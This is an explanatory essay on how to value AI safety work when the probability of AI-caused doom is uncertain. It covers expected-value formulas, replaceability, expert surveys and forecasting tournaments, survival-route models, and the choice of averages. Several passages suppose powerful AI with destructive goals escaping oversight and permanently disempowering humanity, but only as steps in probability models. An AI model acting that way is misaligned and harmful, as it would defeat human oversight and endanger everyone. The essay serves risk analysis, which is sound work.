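# The expected value of AI safety work when the probability of doom is uncertain

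## What goes into an expected-value calculation about AI safety work?

AI safety is the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Technical researchers study how a system's goals form during training, test new models for dangerous behaviour, or look for designs that let operators switch a system off. Others work on laws, company policies and international agreements. The field is small. *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem, 2026), written by a university student weighing up careers, cites a September 2025 count of about 600 technical and 500 non-technical full-time workers.

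Doom, the worst outcome that the field hopes to prevent, is a catastrophe caused by AI that ends in human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. There is no record of earlier civilisations that built such AI, so people can't estimate the probability of doom from past cases. They rely instead on credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). A person's credence that doom will happen, given the effort they expect others to make to prevent it, is nicknamed p(doom). Informed people's figures range from well under 1% to well over 90%.

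The usual way to decide under such uncertainty is to multiply the value of each possible outcome of a choice by its probability and add up the results. The best choice is the one with the highest total, or expected value. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, by the mathematician Häggström (2025), opens with a simple example. A passenger is in a taxi with two close relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes, at a 1% risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Häggström thinks any sane passenger would obviously refuse, and a rough calculation supports this. If each person in the car has forty years left to live, or about 21 million minutes, a 1% risk of death is an expected loss of 210,000 minutes, or 146 days, per person. The expected gain is just under five minutes. The risk would have to be lower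 than about one in four million for the jump to be worthwhile.

### The basic formula

The driver decides whether to take the gamble. Most people who work on AI safety are more like the passenger, who can only plead. Suppose this driver intends to jump, and pleading has an even chance of stopping him. Pleading then cuts the risk by half a percentage point, from 1% to 0.5%. It makes no difference if he would have waited anyway or would jump whatever anyone said.

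The same reasoning gives a formula for safety work. Write $p_0$ for the baseline risk, which is the probability of doom if nobody does the work in question, and $p_1$ for the probability of doom if somebody does. Let $G$ be the value of a future without doom and $B$ the value of a future with it. The expected value of the future is $(1-p_0)G + p_0B$ without the work and $(1-p_1)G + p_1B$ with it. Subtract the one from the other and most of the terms cancel:

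$$\big[(1-p_1)G + p_1B\big] - \big[(1-p_0)G + p_0B\big] = (p_0-p_1)(G-B)$$

The factor $p_0-p_1$ is the difference made, meaning the fall in the probability of doom that the work causes, in percentage points. The factor $G-B$ is the stake. (The algebra assumes that the work changes only how probable doom is, and leaves $G$ and $B$ as they were.) The people who do the work could also have spent their time and money on something else, and the value of that has to come off:

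**value of the work = difference made × stake − what the same effort would have achieved elsewhere**

Suppose a programme of a hundred people lowers the risk of doom from 50% to 49%. If the stake is only the lives of the 8 billion people now alive, this one-percentage-point reduction saves 80 million lives in expectation. Hazem also counts the generations that doom would prevent, which makes the stake larger.

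The calculation subtracts the value of an alternative from the value of safety work, and it must measure both by the same standard. Hazem compares a safety career with donations to the global health charities that GiveWell, a charity evaluator, recommends. Michael Dickens, commenting on that estimate, thought it would be more useful to compare the career with other work on behalf of future generations, because someone who counts benefits to those generations is unlikely to find their best alternative among the health charities.

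### Where p(doom) comes in

The formula uses the amount by which the work reduces p(doom), not p(doom) itself. If the stakes are the same, a fall from 50% to 49% is worth as much as a fall from 2% to 1% or from 99% to 98%.

This is why two people can share a p(doom) and disagree completely about the value of the work. Suppose Anna and Ben both say 50%. Anna thinks the outcome depends on a technical problem that researchers might solve in time, and that the hundred-person programme would reduce the risk by one percentage point. Ben thinks the outcome is already settled, because advanced AI will either turn out benign with no special care or be beyond anyone's power to control, but he cannot tell which. The programme would therefore save 80 million lives in expectation on Anna's view and none on Ben's.

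The online post *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy* argues that a p(doom) above 1% is enough to make AI the most important existential risk, and that a more exact figure would change little about which projects to pursue. One reader objected that the most important risk need not be the best one to work on, because one still has to multiply by the change one expects to make. A reply in the thread accepts this but argues that the starting point hardly matters, because cutting p(doom) from 10% to 1% or from 99% to 90% would multiply the expected value of the future by ten. That is true only of the cut from 99% to 90%, which raises the chance of survival from 1% to 10%. The cut from 10% to 1% raises it from 90% to 99%, an increase of only a tenth. Under the basic formula, the two cuts add the same expected value because each lowers p(doom) by nine percentage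 points.

Still, p(doom) matters as an upper limit on how much risk any programme can remove. Someone who puts the baseline risk at 0.4% cannot credit a programme with reducing it by a full percentage point. Another reader of the post, who works on prioritisation, would prefer robust and widely credible estimates of p(doom) to billions of dollars for risk reduction. This reader argued that budgets depend on such estimates, as do decisions about how long to delay a system for safety testing. That seems right for anyone who controls whether a dangerous system gets built. If a company can choose not to build one, and no rival would build it instead, holding back removes all the risk that the system carries.

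A person's p(doom) also differs from the baseline risk because it already includes the safety work they expect to see, while the baseline leaves out the work being evaluated. The difference is negligible for one extra researcher but may be enormous for the whole field. Someone who trusts governments to step in might give a p(doom) of 10% and still put the risk at 40% if nobody did anything. The 10% is then partly a forecast that the work will get done, so it would be perverse to cite it as a reason for not doing the work. It is safer to ask separately, as one reply to the post suggests, how likely survival is if people do nothing or continue research at the current pace, and how much a sustained effort could reduce the risk.

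### From a programme to a person

Most people can choose only whether to join a hundred-person programme, not whether it exists. Dividing one point among a hundred people gives the average contribution, a hundredth of a point each, but the choice to join depends on the marginal contribution, which is what the programme gains from one more person given everyone already there. The marginal contribution is usually smaller than the average because a sensible programme takes up its most promising problems first and leaves the less promising ones for later recruits.

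How much less the hundredth person adds than the average depends on how quickly returns diminish. If the reduction in risk grows with the square root of the headcount, 25 people achieve half a point, 100 achieve the full point, and the hundredth person adds about 0.005 points, half the average. On a logarithmic curve with the same end points, the hundredth person adds about 0.002 points.

Hazem assumes that each doubling of cumulative research effort removes 5% of the risk, so going from 10,000 to 20,000 researcher-years reduces the risk by the same proportion as going from 1,000 to 2,000. The 5% is a guess, and Hazem could find no measurements to support it. Hazem has since acknowledged two sourcing errors in the overall estimate, thinks others are likely, and endorses it only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply, so its structure is more useful than its figures. Returns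 may also rise for a while. For example, if a project needs ten specialists and has nine, the tenth adds far more than an average share.

The figure of 0.005 points still assumes that the hundredth seat would otherwise stay empty. Somebody else might have taken it, a complication called replaceability. The standard illustration, from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours' article *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), is a surgeon who performs a hundred life-saving operations. Had she chosen another profession, someone else would probably have taken the job, so her choice probably saved fewer than a hundred lives.

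It is hard to know how much to subtract for the good someone else would have done in the same job. 80,000 Hours had at times implied that this correction typically reduces a person's direct impact to almost nothing. In the article, it withdraws that claim and apologises to readers who may have been put off taking jobs at effective organisations. The correction can be smaller because an employer may find nobody else suitable at the salary on offer, and the person hired is normally the top candidate, sometimes by a wide margin. The runner-up is also free to do something useful elsewhere.

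Some invented figures show how much these considerations can change the answer. Suppose there is a 60% chance that someone else would have filled the hundredth seat, and that the substitute would have done 80% as well. Then 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of the hundredth person's contribution would have happened anyway, and the hundredth person adds the remaining 52%. If the substitute instead does other safety work that nobody else would have done, and it is half as valuable as the hundredth person's, this adds 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%, for a total of 82%.

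Hazem settles on 30% and calls this a judgement call. As evidence that safety researchers are at least partly irreplaceable, Hazem notes that applications to MATS, a training programme for them, are growing 1.8-fold a year while the supply of working researchers grows only 1.25-fold. The gap could mean that good candidates are scarce, which would make each capable recruit hard to replace, or that paid positions are scarce, in which case rejected applicants could replace those who are hired.

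The last step is to subtract the good the person would have done otherwise. At 52% of 0.005 percentage points, the hundredth person lowers the risk by about 0.0026 points, which saves roughly 200,000 of 8 billion lives in expectation. Suppose the same person could instead have earned a high salary and given $40,000 a year for forty years to charities that save a life for $4,000, a price within GiveWell's range that Hazem adopts. That would save 400 lives. According to 80,000 Hours, replaceability barely reduces the impact of such gifts, at least for people who give away 30% or more of their income, because so few people do this that the money very likely would not have gone to charity otherwise.

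The comparison looks lopsided only because the example assumes the programme lowers the probability of doom by a full percentage point. Four hundred lives out of 8 billion is one in twenty million, so a career that lowers the probability by less than that does less good than the donations, if only those 8 billion lives are counted. Whether anyone can tell such a small difference from none, or ought to act on it, is a separate problem.

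### Easy, contested and doomed worlds

Everything above assumed that the probability of doom falls from 50% to 49%. Replacing that assumption with an estimate requires a view about what kind of situation humanity is in. In an easy world, AI goes well without the extra work. In a contested world, the extra work can change whether doom happens. In a doomed world, no feasible amount of work prevents doom.

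Safety work can lower the risk only in a contested world. A person's p(doom) doesn't show how much credence they give to that world, because some contested worlds end well and others end badly. Anna and Ben both put p(doom) at 50%, but Anna gives a contested world a good deal of credence and Ben gives it none. The calculation therefore has to convert credences in easy, contested and doomed worlds into an estimate of how much difference the work makes.

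## What do published probabilities of doom measure?

Published probabilities of doom differ widely, partly because people disagree and partly because they answered different questions. Hardly anyone gave the baseline risk that the formula needs.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs the best-known surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the results of the 2023 round. The 2,778 respondents, 15% of those contacted, had recently published at six leading AI venues. Nearly all answered one of three questions about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which is close to doom as defined above.

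| Suggested cause and time limit | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The surveyed researchers' median estimate was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or disempowerment. The mean was about three times as high because a minority gave very high figures. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines all said that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

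The median in the second row, for a catastrophe that happens because people can't control AI, is twice the median for a catastrophe caused by AI advances in general. The general category includes the narrower one, so the narrower one can't be more probable. No respondent contradicted themselves, since each saw at most one of the questions, but Grace's team assigned the questions at random, so the wording probably caused the difference. Grace and colleagues count such effects as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts. They also cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of the risk differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when the graduates first saw the odds of some other unlikely events.

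AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports a 10% response rate and 1,580 usable respondents. On the general question, the median doubled to 10%, while the mean rose only to 18.3%. The doubling probably overstates the change, because people tend to answer in round numbers and a small shift in opinion can move the median from one round number to the next. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

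With response rates this low, the people who reply may be unusually worried or unusually relaxed. In the journal version of the 2023 survey, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This reduces the concern that some groups are overrepresented, but within each group, worried people could still have been more likely to reply. According to Portfolio, the 2024 sample also probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its names.

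It's also unclear whose opinion should count. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a smaller survey, found that the AI experts who knew least about safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Perhaps they would worry more if they knew the arguments. But people who already worry are more likely to read up on safety, and the correlation alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

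### Forecasting tournaments

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get more careful answers through its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in late 2022. AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of forecasting events such as geopolitical ones, spent months making forecasts and trying to change one another's minds. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor summarise the results in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. The median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. The middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%, and three quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less.

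Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers paid those who persuaded others. In a follow-up study, the institute traced much of the disagreement to differences in worldview that go well beyond AI. If that is right, more argument about AI alone is unlikely to lead the two groups to agree.

Nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. This gives participants a reason to think hard if they expect others to do the same, but also a reason to guess which views are popular.

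Forecasts of opinion are easy to mistake for forecasts of events. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel called LEAP, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, and its report at first presented one result as the probability that AI progress would be rapid. The institute corrected the wording after a critic objected. According to the corrected version, which a reader quotes in a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert expected 23% of the panellists to say, by 2030, that events most resembled the "rapid" scenario. An expert could give that answer while being almost certain that progress would be slow, if they expected about a quarter of the panel to judge it rapid.

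### Which catastrophe, by when, and with how much effort?

The tournament's 3% and the AI Impacts medians of 5% and 10% are probabilities of different outcomes. The tournament figure covers only extinction, and only until 2100. The surveys also count permanent disempowerment, and two of their three questions set no deadline. According to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a third outcome in late spring 2026, a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of at least 10% of the world's population. This differs from doom because humanity might recover from losing 800 million people, and could permanently lose control of its future without that many deaths.

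Deadlines can matter even more. A constant risk of 0.1% a year would add up to about 1% over a decade, 7% by 2100 and 63% over a thousand years. People who agree on the annual risk could therefore give very different probabilities because they use different deadlines.

The estimates that circulated in September 2026 are hard to compare for this reason. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. The summary of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives the period as "this decade", which shortens it from ten years to about four. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports Hubinger's figure with two others. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% and gave no time limit. Marcus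 Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

Williams's condition makes his figure the closest of the three to a baseline risk, at least for someone working on regulation. The AI Impacts questions don't specify how much effort people will make, so one respondent might assume strict international controls and another none at all. A government deciding whether to regulate can't tell from the median of 10% whether respondents assumed that it would.

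*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at Harvard that gives a hint of how much this could matter. The survey put a version of the AI Impacts question to the audience at an event, with the word "unimpeded" added in brackets. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among AI researchers surveyed in 2023. Most of the gap may have nothing to do with that word, because people who attend such an event are likely to be worried already. Isolating the word's effect would require randomly assigning the two wordings within a single group.

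The baseline for evaluating AI safety work leaves out only the work being evaluated, so it can include all the safety effort that companies would make anyway. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argues that the probabilistic approach is useless because AI has no clear baseline. Asteroids have one, the risk if nobody tries to deflect them, but companies make AI systems controllable in the ordinary course of making them useful. The reader seems right that AI has no starting point free of safety effort, but the approach doesn't require one.

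### Multiplying the ways to survive

A different method is to build p(doom) up from parts. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways in which humanity might survive:

- **Technical plateau:** the science proves too hard, and nobody manages to build extremely powerful AI.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would lead to it.
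- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** some systems do have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Doom requires all four to fail. To find its probability, take the chance that the first fails, multiply it by the chance that the second fails given that the first has failed, and continue in the same way. Writing $T$, $C$, $A$ and $O$ for the success of each, with $\neg$ for failure:

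$$P(\text{doom}) = P(\neg T)\times P(\neg C\mid \neg T)\times P(\neg A\mid \neg T,\neg C)\times P(\neg O\mid \neg T,\neg C,\neg A)$$

One of their examples is an "alignment fan", who puts most hope in the third route.

| Way to survive | Chance of success if the earlier ones fail | Chance of failure | Probability that all have failed so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 10% | 90% | 90% |
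| Cultural plateau | 20% | 80% | 72% |
| Alignment | 50% | 50% | 36% |
| Oversight | 40% | 60% | 21.6% |

The alignment fan's p(doom) is thus 21.6%. Small disagreements about each route compound. Someone who gives every route a 90% chance gets a p(doom) of 0.01%, and someone who gives every route 10% gets about 66%. Someone who can only place each chance between 5% and 25% gets a range from 32% to 81% (the paper mistakenly gives the lower end as 24%).

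Cappelen and colleagues think extreme optimism is unreasonable because each route to survival faces serious obstacles. A technical plateau is doubtful given how much money and talent is going into AI. A ban would need rivals to cooperate when each gains by continuing to develop AI. Humans and powerful AI systems may compete for resources, and oversight would have to work almost perfectly for thousands of years. They conclude that p(doom) is at least about 5%. Even someone who sees an 80% chance of a technical plateau or a ban must think alignment or oversight has more than a 75% chance of succeeding if neither happens to get below 5%. "Doom" here includes near-extinction and a loss of human autonomy, but not the mere loss of political control to AI. The estimate covers a few thousand years, so it is higher than a forecast for 2100 would be.

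Unlike a survey, this method lets readers see which assumptions about human effort went into the answer. The 20% chance given to a cultural plateau, for example, is a prediction about what governments will do. If they never attempt a ban, that route is certain to fail, and the alignment fan's p(doom) rises from 21.6% to 27%. By the same arithmetic, research that raised the chance of successful oversight from 40% to 50% would cut p(doom) by 3.6 percentage points, from 21.6% to 18%.

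All of this assumes that work on one route doesn't affect the others. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, a commentary on the paper, doubts this. He accepts the formula but thinks people are likely to put the wrong numbers into it. Someone with no idea how likely any route is might give each one 50% and arrive at a p(doom) of 6.25%. But some methods of oversight would rely on aligned AI systems to watch the others, and those methods are unavailable if alignment has failed. If they accounted for half of oversight's chance of success, that chance would fall from 50% to 25%, and p(doom) would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or about 9.4%. Grossi then treats bans as another method of oversight, which has also failed by this stage. If the original 50% is split equally among three kinds of method and only one is still available, oversight has a one in six chance of success and p(doom) rises to 10.4%.

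These numbers come from spreading probability evenly over whatever categories one happens to list, a principle that Grossi admits is controversial. The warning about dependence holds even without that principle. Judging how likely oversight is to succeed requires picturing a world where alignment has already failed, which is harder than it sounds.

Grossi's other objection is more serious. It draws on economists' distinction between risk, where the odds are known, and uncertainty, where they are not. The list of four routes to survival may be incomplete, and Cappelen and colleagues suggest adding a fifth for "other survival stories", but nobody knows what chance to give it. A 50% chance halves p(doom) from 6.25% to about 3.1%. If the fifth route is really four separate routes with a 50% chance each, p(doom) drops to 0.39%. Because nobody can say how many unknown routes there are, Grossi concludes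 that there may be no sensible number, or even a range, for p(doom) as a whole. At most, people can give a figure that assumes the list is complete.

### Are the estimates too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They see three ways to justify a probability to someone who doubts it. An insurer can point to past accidents, but AI catastrophe has no relevant precedents. An astronomer can use physics to extrapolate from small asteroid impacts to large ones, but there is no comparable theory of how AI and its governance will develop. That leaves personal judgement, and careful people's judgements differed widely in the tournament.

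Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why forecasters' track records can't help us decide whose probability of doom to believe. One forecaster knows the true probability of every event. A second gives the same forecasts, except that she never goes below 1%, so she could overestimate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of ten thousand. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that the first forecaster is better under one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

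The numbers are so large because very unlikely events make up a tiny part of that test. On 500 events that each had a one-in-ten-thousand chance, the second forecaster would expect five to happen and would probably see none, which would show that her forecasts were too high. But AI catastrophe resembles none of the events that could go into such a test, so skill at forecasting them might not carry over to it. The essay also gives reasons to suspect that the published figures are too high. One is that people who think AI could transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers.

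Narayanan and Kapoor direct this argument at public policy. They argue that a government must justify its restrictions to the people it restricts, and that a guess is not enough. They don't object to companies and other private decision makers using forecasts, which would presumably include someone choosing a career. They say governments should adopt policies that help whether the risk is large or negligible, and should not restrict AI development.

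The usual reply is that any decision implies some probability. Suppose a regulation would remove a tenth of the baseline risk but do as much harm to society as the loss of 10 million lives. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, the regulation is worth having if the baseline risk is above 1.25%, since a tenth of 1.25% of 8 billion is 10 million. A government that weighs the benefit against the harm and rejects the regulation is acting as if the risk were lower than that. A government that accepts only policies that would help even at negligible risk will reject every regulation of this kind, so in practice it treats the risk as negligible. One reader of the essay makes the related point that if the forecasts are so unreliable, we can't be confident that restricting AI would be unnecessary, let alone that it would probably increase the danger, as the essay claims.

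Refusing the regulation doesn't always reveal a belief about the risk. A government might refuse because it lacks a justification it could offer its citizens, or because it is generally averse to acting on unknown probabilities. The reply also doesn't improve the published figures, but it does change how good they have to be, because the decision depends only on whether the baseline risk is above or below 1.25%. The tournament's medians, 0.38% and 3%, lie on opposite sides of that threshold, so if they were estimates of the baseline risk, whether to regulate would depend on which group was right. If the regulation cost the equivalent of 1 million lives, the threshold would be 0.125%, and both medians would be high enough to justify it.

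## Does it matter that the probability is itself uncertain?

After comparing these estimates, a person might have no single p(doom) and think only that it lies somewhere between 1% and 99%. For many decisions, this uncertainty makes no difference. The taxi passenger in the earlier example faces a 1% risk of a fatal crash. Suppose half the city's drivers have practised the jump and carry a 0.1% risk, the other half carry a 1.9% risk, and the passenger can't tell which kind is driving. The chance of dying is still 0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 1.9% = 1%, so refusing is as sensible as before.

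The same goes for doom. If a person gives credence $c_i$ to a world where the risk is $r_i$, their overall probability of doom is the average of those risks, weighted by the credences:

$$P(\text{doom})=\sum_i c_i\,r_i$$

In expected value, a risk that could be anywhere from 1% to 99% but averages 50% counts the same as a known 50%. A programme that lowers the risk by one percentage point, whatever the true risk is, saves 80 million lives in expectation in both cases. The average is also enough to value a programme that removes a tenth of whatever risk there is. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 99%, the programme removes either 0.1 or 9.9 percentage points, which averages to five points, a tenth of 50%.

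The spread matters if the work helps more in some worlds than in others and the average hides this. Suppose a programme removes one point when the risk is near 50% but nothing when it is near 1% or 99%. It is worth a full point to someone who knows the risk is 50%, and nothing to someone who thinks it is either 1% or 99%. Anna and Ben disagreed in roughly this way. (How the effect of work really varies with the baseline is a question for the next section.)

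The spread also matters if a person can learn something before committing, provided that what they learn could change their choice. The passenger gains nothing by asking about the driver's experience, because even a 0.1% risk is far above the one in four million at which jumping becomes worthwhile.

### "Dissolving" AI risk

Bates (2022), in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, tried to estimate the spread and concluded that the danger is probably much smaller than most people in the field believe. Bates, a health economist who posts online as Froolow, started from a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in which AI causes a catastrophe only if six steps all happen. Bates asked 42 readers of AI risk forums, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert, how probable each step was if the earlier ones had happened.

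The questions were conditional on somebody inventing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. They covered only AI that escapes human control, but doom could also happen if people deliberately used AI to destroy others.

| Step, given the earlier ones | Average answer | Probability of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 97.2% |
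| Safe AGI is much harder to build than attractive but unsafe AGI | 72.8% | 70.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives it a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 44.2% |
| It gains the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 37.6% |
| It permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 21.5% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 18.7% |

The product, 18.7%, is fairly close to the 23.2% that respondents gave on average when Bates asked for the overall probability directly.

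Multiplying averages ignores how much the answers vary, so Bates borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to explain why we see no alien civilisations. A computer created 5,000 imaginary respondents by taking one real person's answer to the first question, a randomly chosen person's answer to the second, and so on, then multiplying the six answers. Low answers affect the product more than high ones do. Six answers of 60% multiply to about 5%. Changing one to 10% and another to 100% lowers the product to 1.3%, because even 100%, the highest possible answer, can't make up for the low one.

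Most of the simulated risks were therefore small, with a long tail of large ones. Slightly more than half were below 3%, and around 5% were at 50% or higher. Bates gives 1.6% as the best single estimate, but puts more weight on the claim that the risk is more likely than not under 3%. Bates wrote the essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable funder, which had said that 3% would be low enough to change its direction. The essay later won a third prize of $25,000 from another funder, Open Philanthropy. Schukraft cautions in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the judges don't endorse every argument in the winning entries.

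### Which average belongs in the calculation?

If the simulation is right, the probability of catastrophe can't be 1.6%, because the 5% of simulated worlds with a risk of at least 50% contribute at least 0.05 × 50% = 2.5 percentage points. Bates got 1.6% by taking a geometric mean of odds. He converted each of the 5,000 risks into odds, multiplied the odds together, took the 5,000th root, and converted the result back into a probability. The arithmetic mean of the same risks is about 9.7%, six times as high.

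An expected-value calculation needs the arithmetic mean of the possible probabilities, because that mean matches how often the outcome happens. Imagine 200 worlds, half with a 1% risk of doom and half with a 49% risk. We should expect doom in one of the first hundred and 49 of the second, which is 50 of the 200, or 25%. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%. Now suppose a ban on AI would remove the risk entirely but do as much harm as a 15% risk of doom. The ban would do more good than harm on average, because it removes a 25% risk, but anyone who relied on the geometric mean would put the risk at 9% and reject it.

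A median can mislead even more. If 51 worlds out of 100 have no risk and 49 have a 20% risk, the median risk is zero and the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%, but the probability of doom is still 9.8%.

The case for geometric means is stronger when combining several experts' forecasts into one, and some forecasters report that they do well in tests. But this use is also disputed. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and has no idea whom to trust. The geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of 3.2%. The post recommends the arithmetic mean of the probabilities, 5.5%, which the formula above also gives for equal credence in the two experts. With geometric averaging, a single expert who answers zero makes the result zero, whatever the others answer.

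In the discussion under the essay, Bates defended the geometric mean only as a weak preference and agreed that no single average replaces the full distribution. That is fair, but someone deciding whether to fund a programme eventually needs a single probability to calculate its expected value, and the headline figure is the wrong one to use.

The simulation also affected the result less than it appears to. When the computer picks each answer independently, the arithmetic mean of the products equals the product of the arithmetic means, so multiplying the arithmetic means of the steps gives 9.7% without a simulation. The earlier 18.7% was higher because the averages in the table are geometric too, and most answers at several steps were high. The whole fall from 18.7% to 1.6% therefore comes from changing what gets averaged and how.

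Independence is a questionable assumption because people who are optimistic about one step tend to be optimistic about others. One commenter imagined two experts, one giving 10% at all six steps and the other 99%. Their overall probabilities are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If their answers are mixed at random, as in the simulation, the average product is only 2.6%. Bates found some correlation among the real answers, though less than the commenter had feared. When Bates multiplied each respondent's own six answers together, the arithmetic mean of the products was 17.3%, close to the figure the essay set out to correct.

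### Uncertainty about the model itself

Several commenters objected that the six-step chain largely determined the answer in advance, because it treats catastrophe as something that happens only if everything goes wrong. One could equally assume that survival requires everything to go right. Someone who puts every step at 60% gets a 4.7% chance of catastrophe from the chain. If survival instead depends on six safeguards all holding, each with a 60% chance, the chance of survival is 4.7% and the chance of catastrophe is 95.3%.

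Neither model is obviously right, so a careful estimate would give some credence to each. Giving 90% credence to the chain and 10% to the safeguards yields 0.9 × 4.7% + 0.1 × 95.3% = 13.7%, most of which comes from the safeguards model, even though the person thinks it is probably wrong. Bates agreed that uncertainty about structure matters and had left it for another essay, but added that a different structure might also lower the risk of this particular catastrophe. Grossi had a similar worry about the four survival routes, because uncertainty about the numbers in a calculation doesn't cover the steps it leaves out.

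The results also depend on a few extreme answers. When Bates dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, the headline figure rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

Another problem is that the survey measured disagreement between people, not each person's own uncertainty. Suppose one respondent believes that survival is roughly a coin toss, and another believes that safe AI is either almost certain or almost impossible but can't tell which. Both would answer 50%. Only the second would learn much by finding out how hard the problem is, but the simulation treats their answers the same way. Bates didn't let people enter a spread of probabilities, and some respondents said they couldn't answer accurately without one.

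Even a correct spread doesn't show by itself whether work is futile. Here are three ways to believe in a 10% risk:

| Possible risks | Credences |
|---|---|
| 9.9% or 10.1% | 50% each |
| 1% or 19% | 50% each |
| 0.1% or 99.1% | 90% and 10% |

If doom is almost certain in one possible world and almost impossible in the other, safety work can change little within either world, but it can still help if people can influence which world comes about. Suppose AI would almost certainly cause doom if anyone could build it, and almost certainly would not if only developers with competent safety teams could. A government that restricted AI development to those developers would then remove 99 percentage points of risk. Uncertainty about what governments will do therefore calls for a different response from uncertainty about facts of nature, such as how hard a technical problem is.

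### What is it worth to know which world we are in?

An example from the discussion of Bates's essay shows why learning can be valuable. A homeowner believes that her house has a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder tells her that houses in the area wired by one bad electrician have a 50% risk, and the rest have a 1% risk. At a flat 10%, she might have bought expensive insurance. Now her best move is to find out who wired her house, then replace the wiring if it was the bad electrician or stop worrying if it wasn't.

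Much the same choice arises in AI safety if different work suits different worlds. Suppose a funder can pay for research or for a campaign to halt AI development, but not both. Research lowers the probability of doom by four percentage points in a contested world and does nothing in a doomed one, where the technical problem is too hard to solve in time. The campaign lowers it by three points in a doomed world, since a halt doesn't require solving the problem, and does nothing in a contested one. (A world is doomed only relative to a kind of work, in this case research.)

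With even credence in the two worlds, research is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2 points in expectation and the campaign is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so the funder should choose research. If the funder could find out which world it is first, the expected reduction would be 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5 points. The value of the information is the difference, 1.5 points, or 120 million of 8 billion lives. In general, if $c$ is the credence in a contested world,

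$$\text{value of information}=\big[4c+3(1-c)\big]-\max\big(4c,\;3(1-c)\big)$$

| Credence in a contested world | Research | Campaign | Learning first | Gain from learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3.8 | 0.15 | 3.95 | 0.15 |
| 80% | 3.2 | 0.6 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 43% | 1.7 | 1.7 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| 5% | 0.2 | 2.85 | 3.05 | 0.2 |

Learning is worth most when the two options look equally good, at a credence of 3/7, or about 43%. At 95%, the funder would choose research anyway and would be right 19 times out of 20, so learning adds only 0.15 points.

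Real studies don't provide certainty, and this reduces their value most when the funder's credence is already close to 0% or 100%. At 50% credence in a contested world, a study that identifies the right world 80% of the time would add 0.8 points, about half of what certainty would add. At 95% credence it would add nothing, because even if the study pointed to a doomed world, the funder's credence in a contested one would fall only to 83%, and research would still be the better choice.

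Learning can also take time that the funder doesn't have. At 50% credence, waiting for a certain answer is worthwhile if the delay reduces the later work's effect by less than 43%, because the remaining 57% of 3.5 points equals the 2 points available now. At 95% credence, even a 4% loss makes waiting worse than acting now. A funder with enough money for both research and the campaign has less reason to wait, since the answer would only save the money spent on the option that doesn't work.

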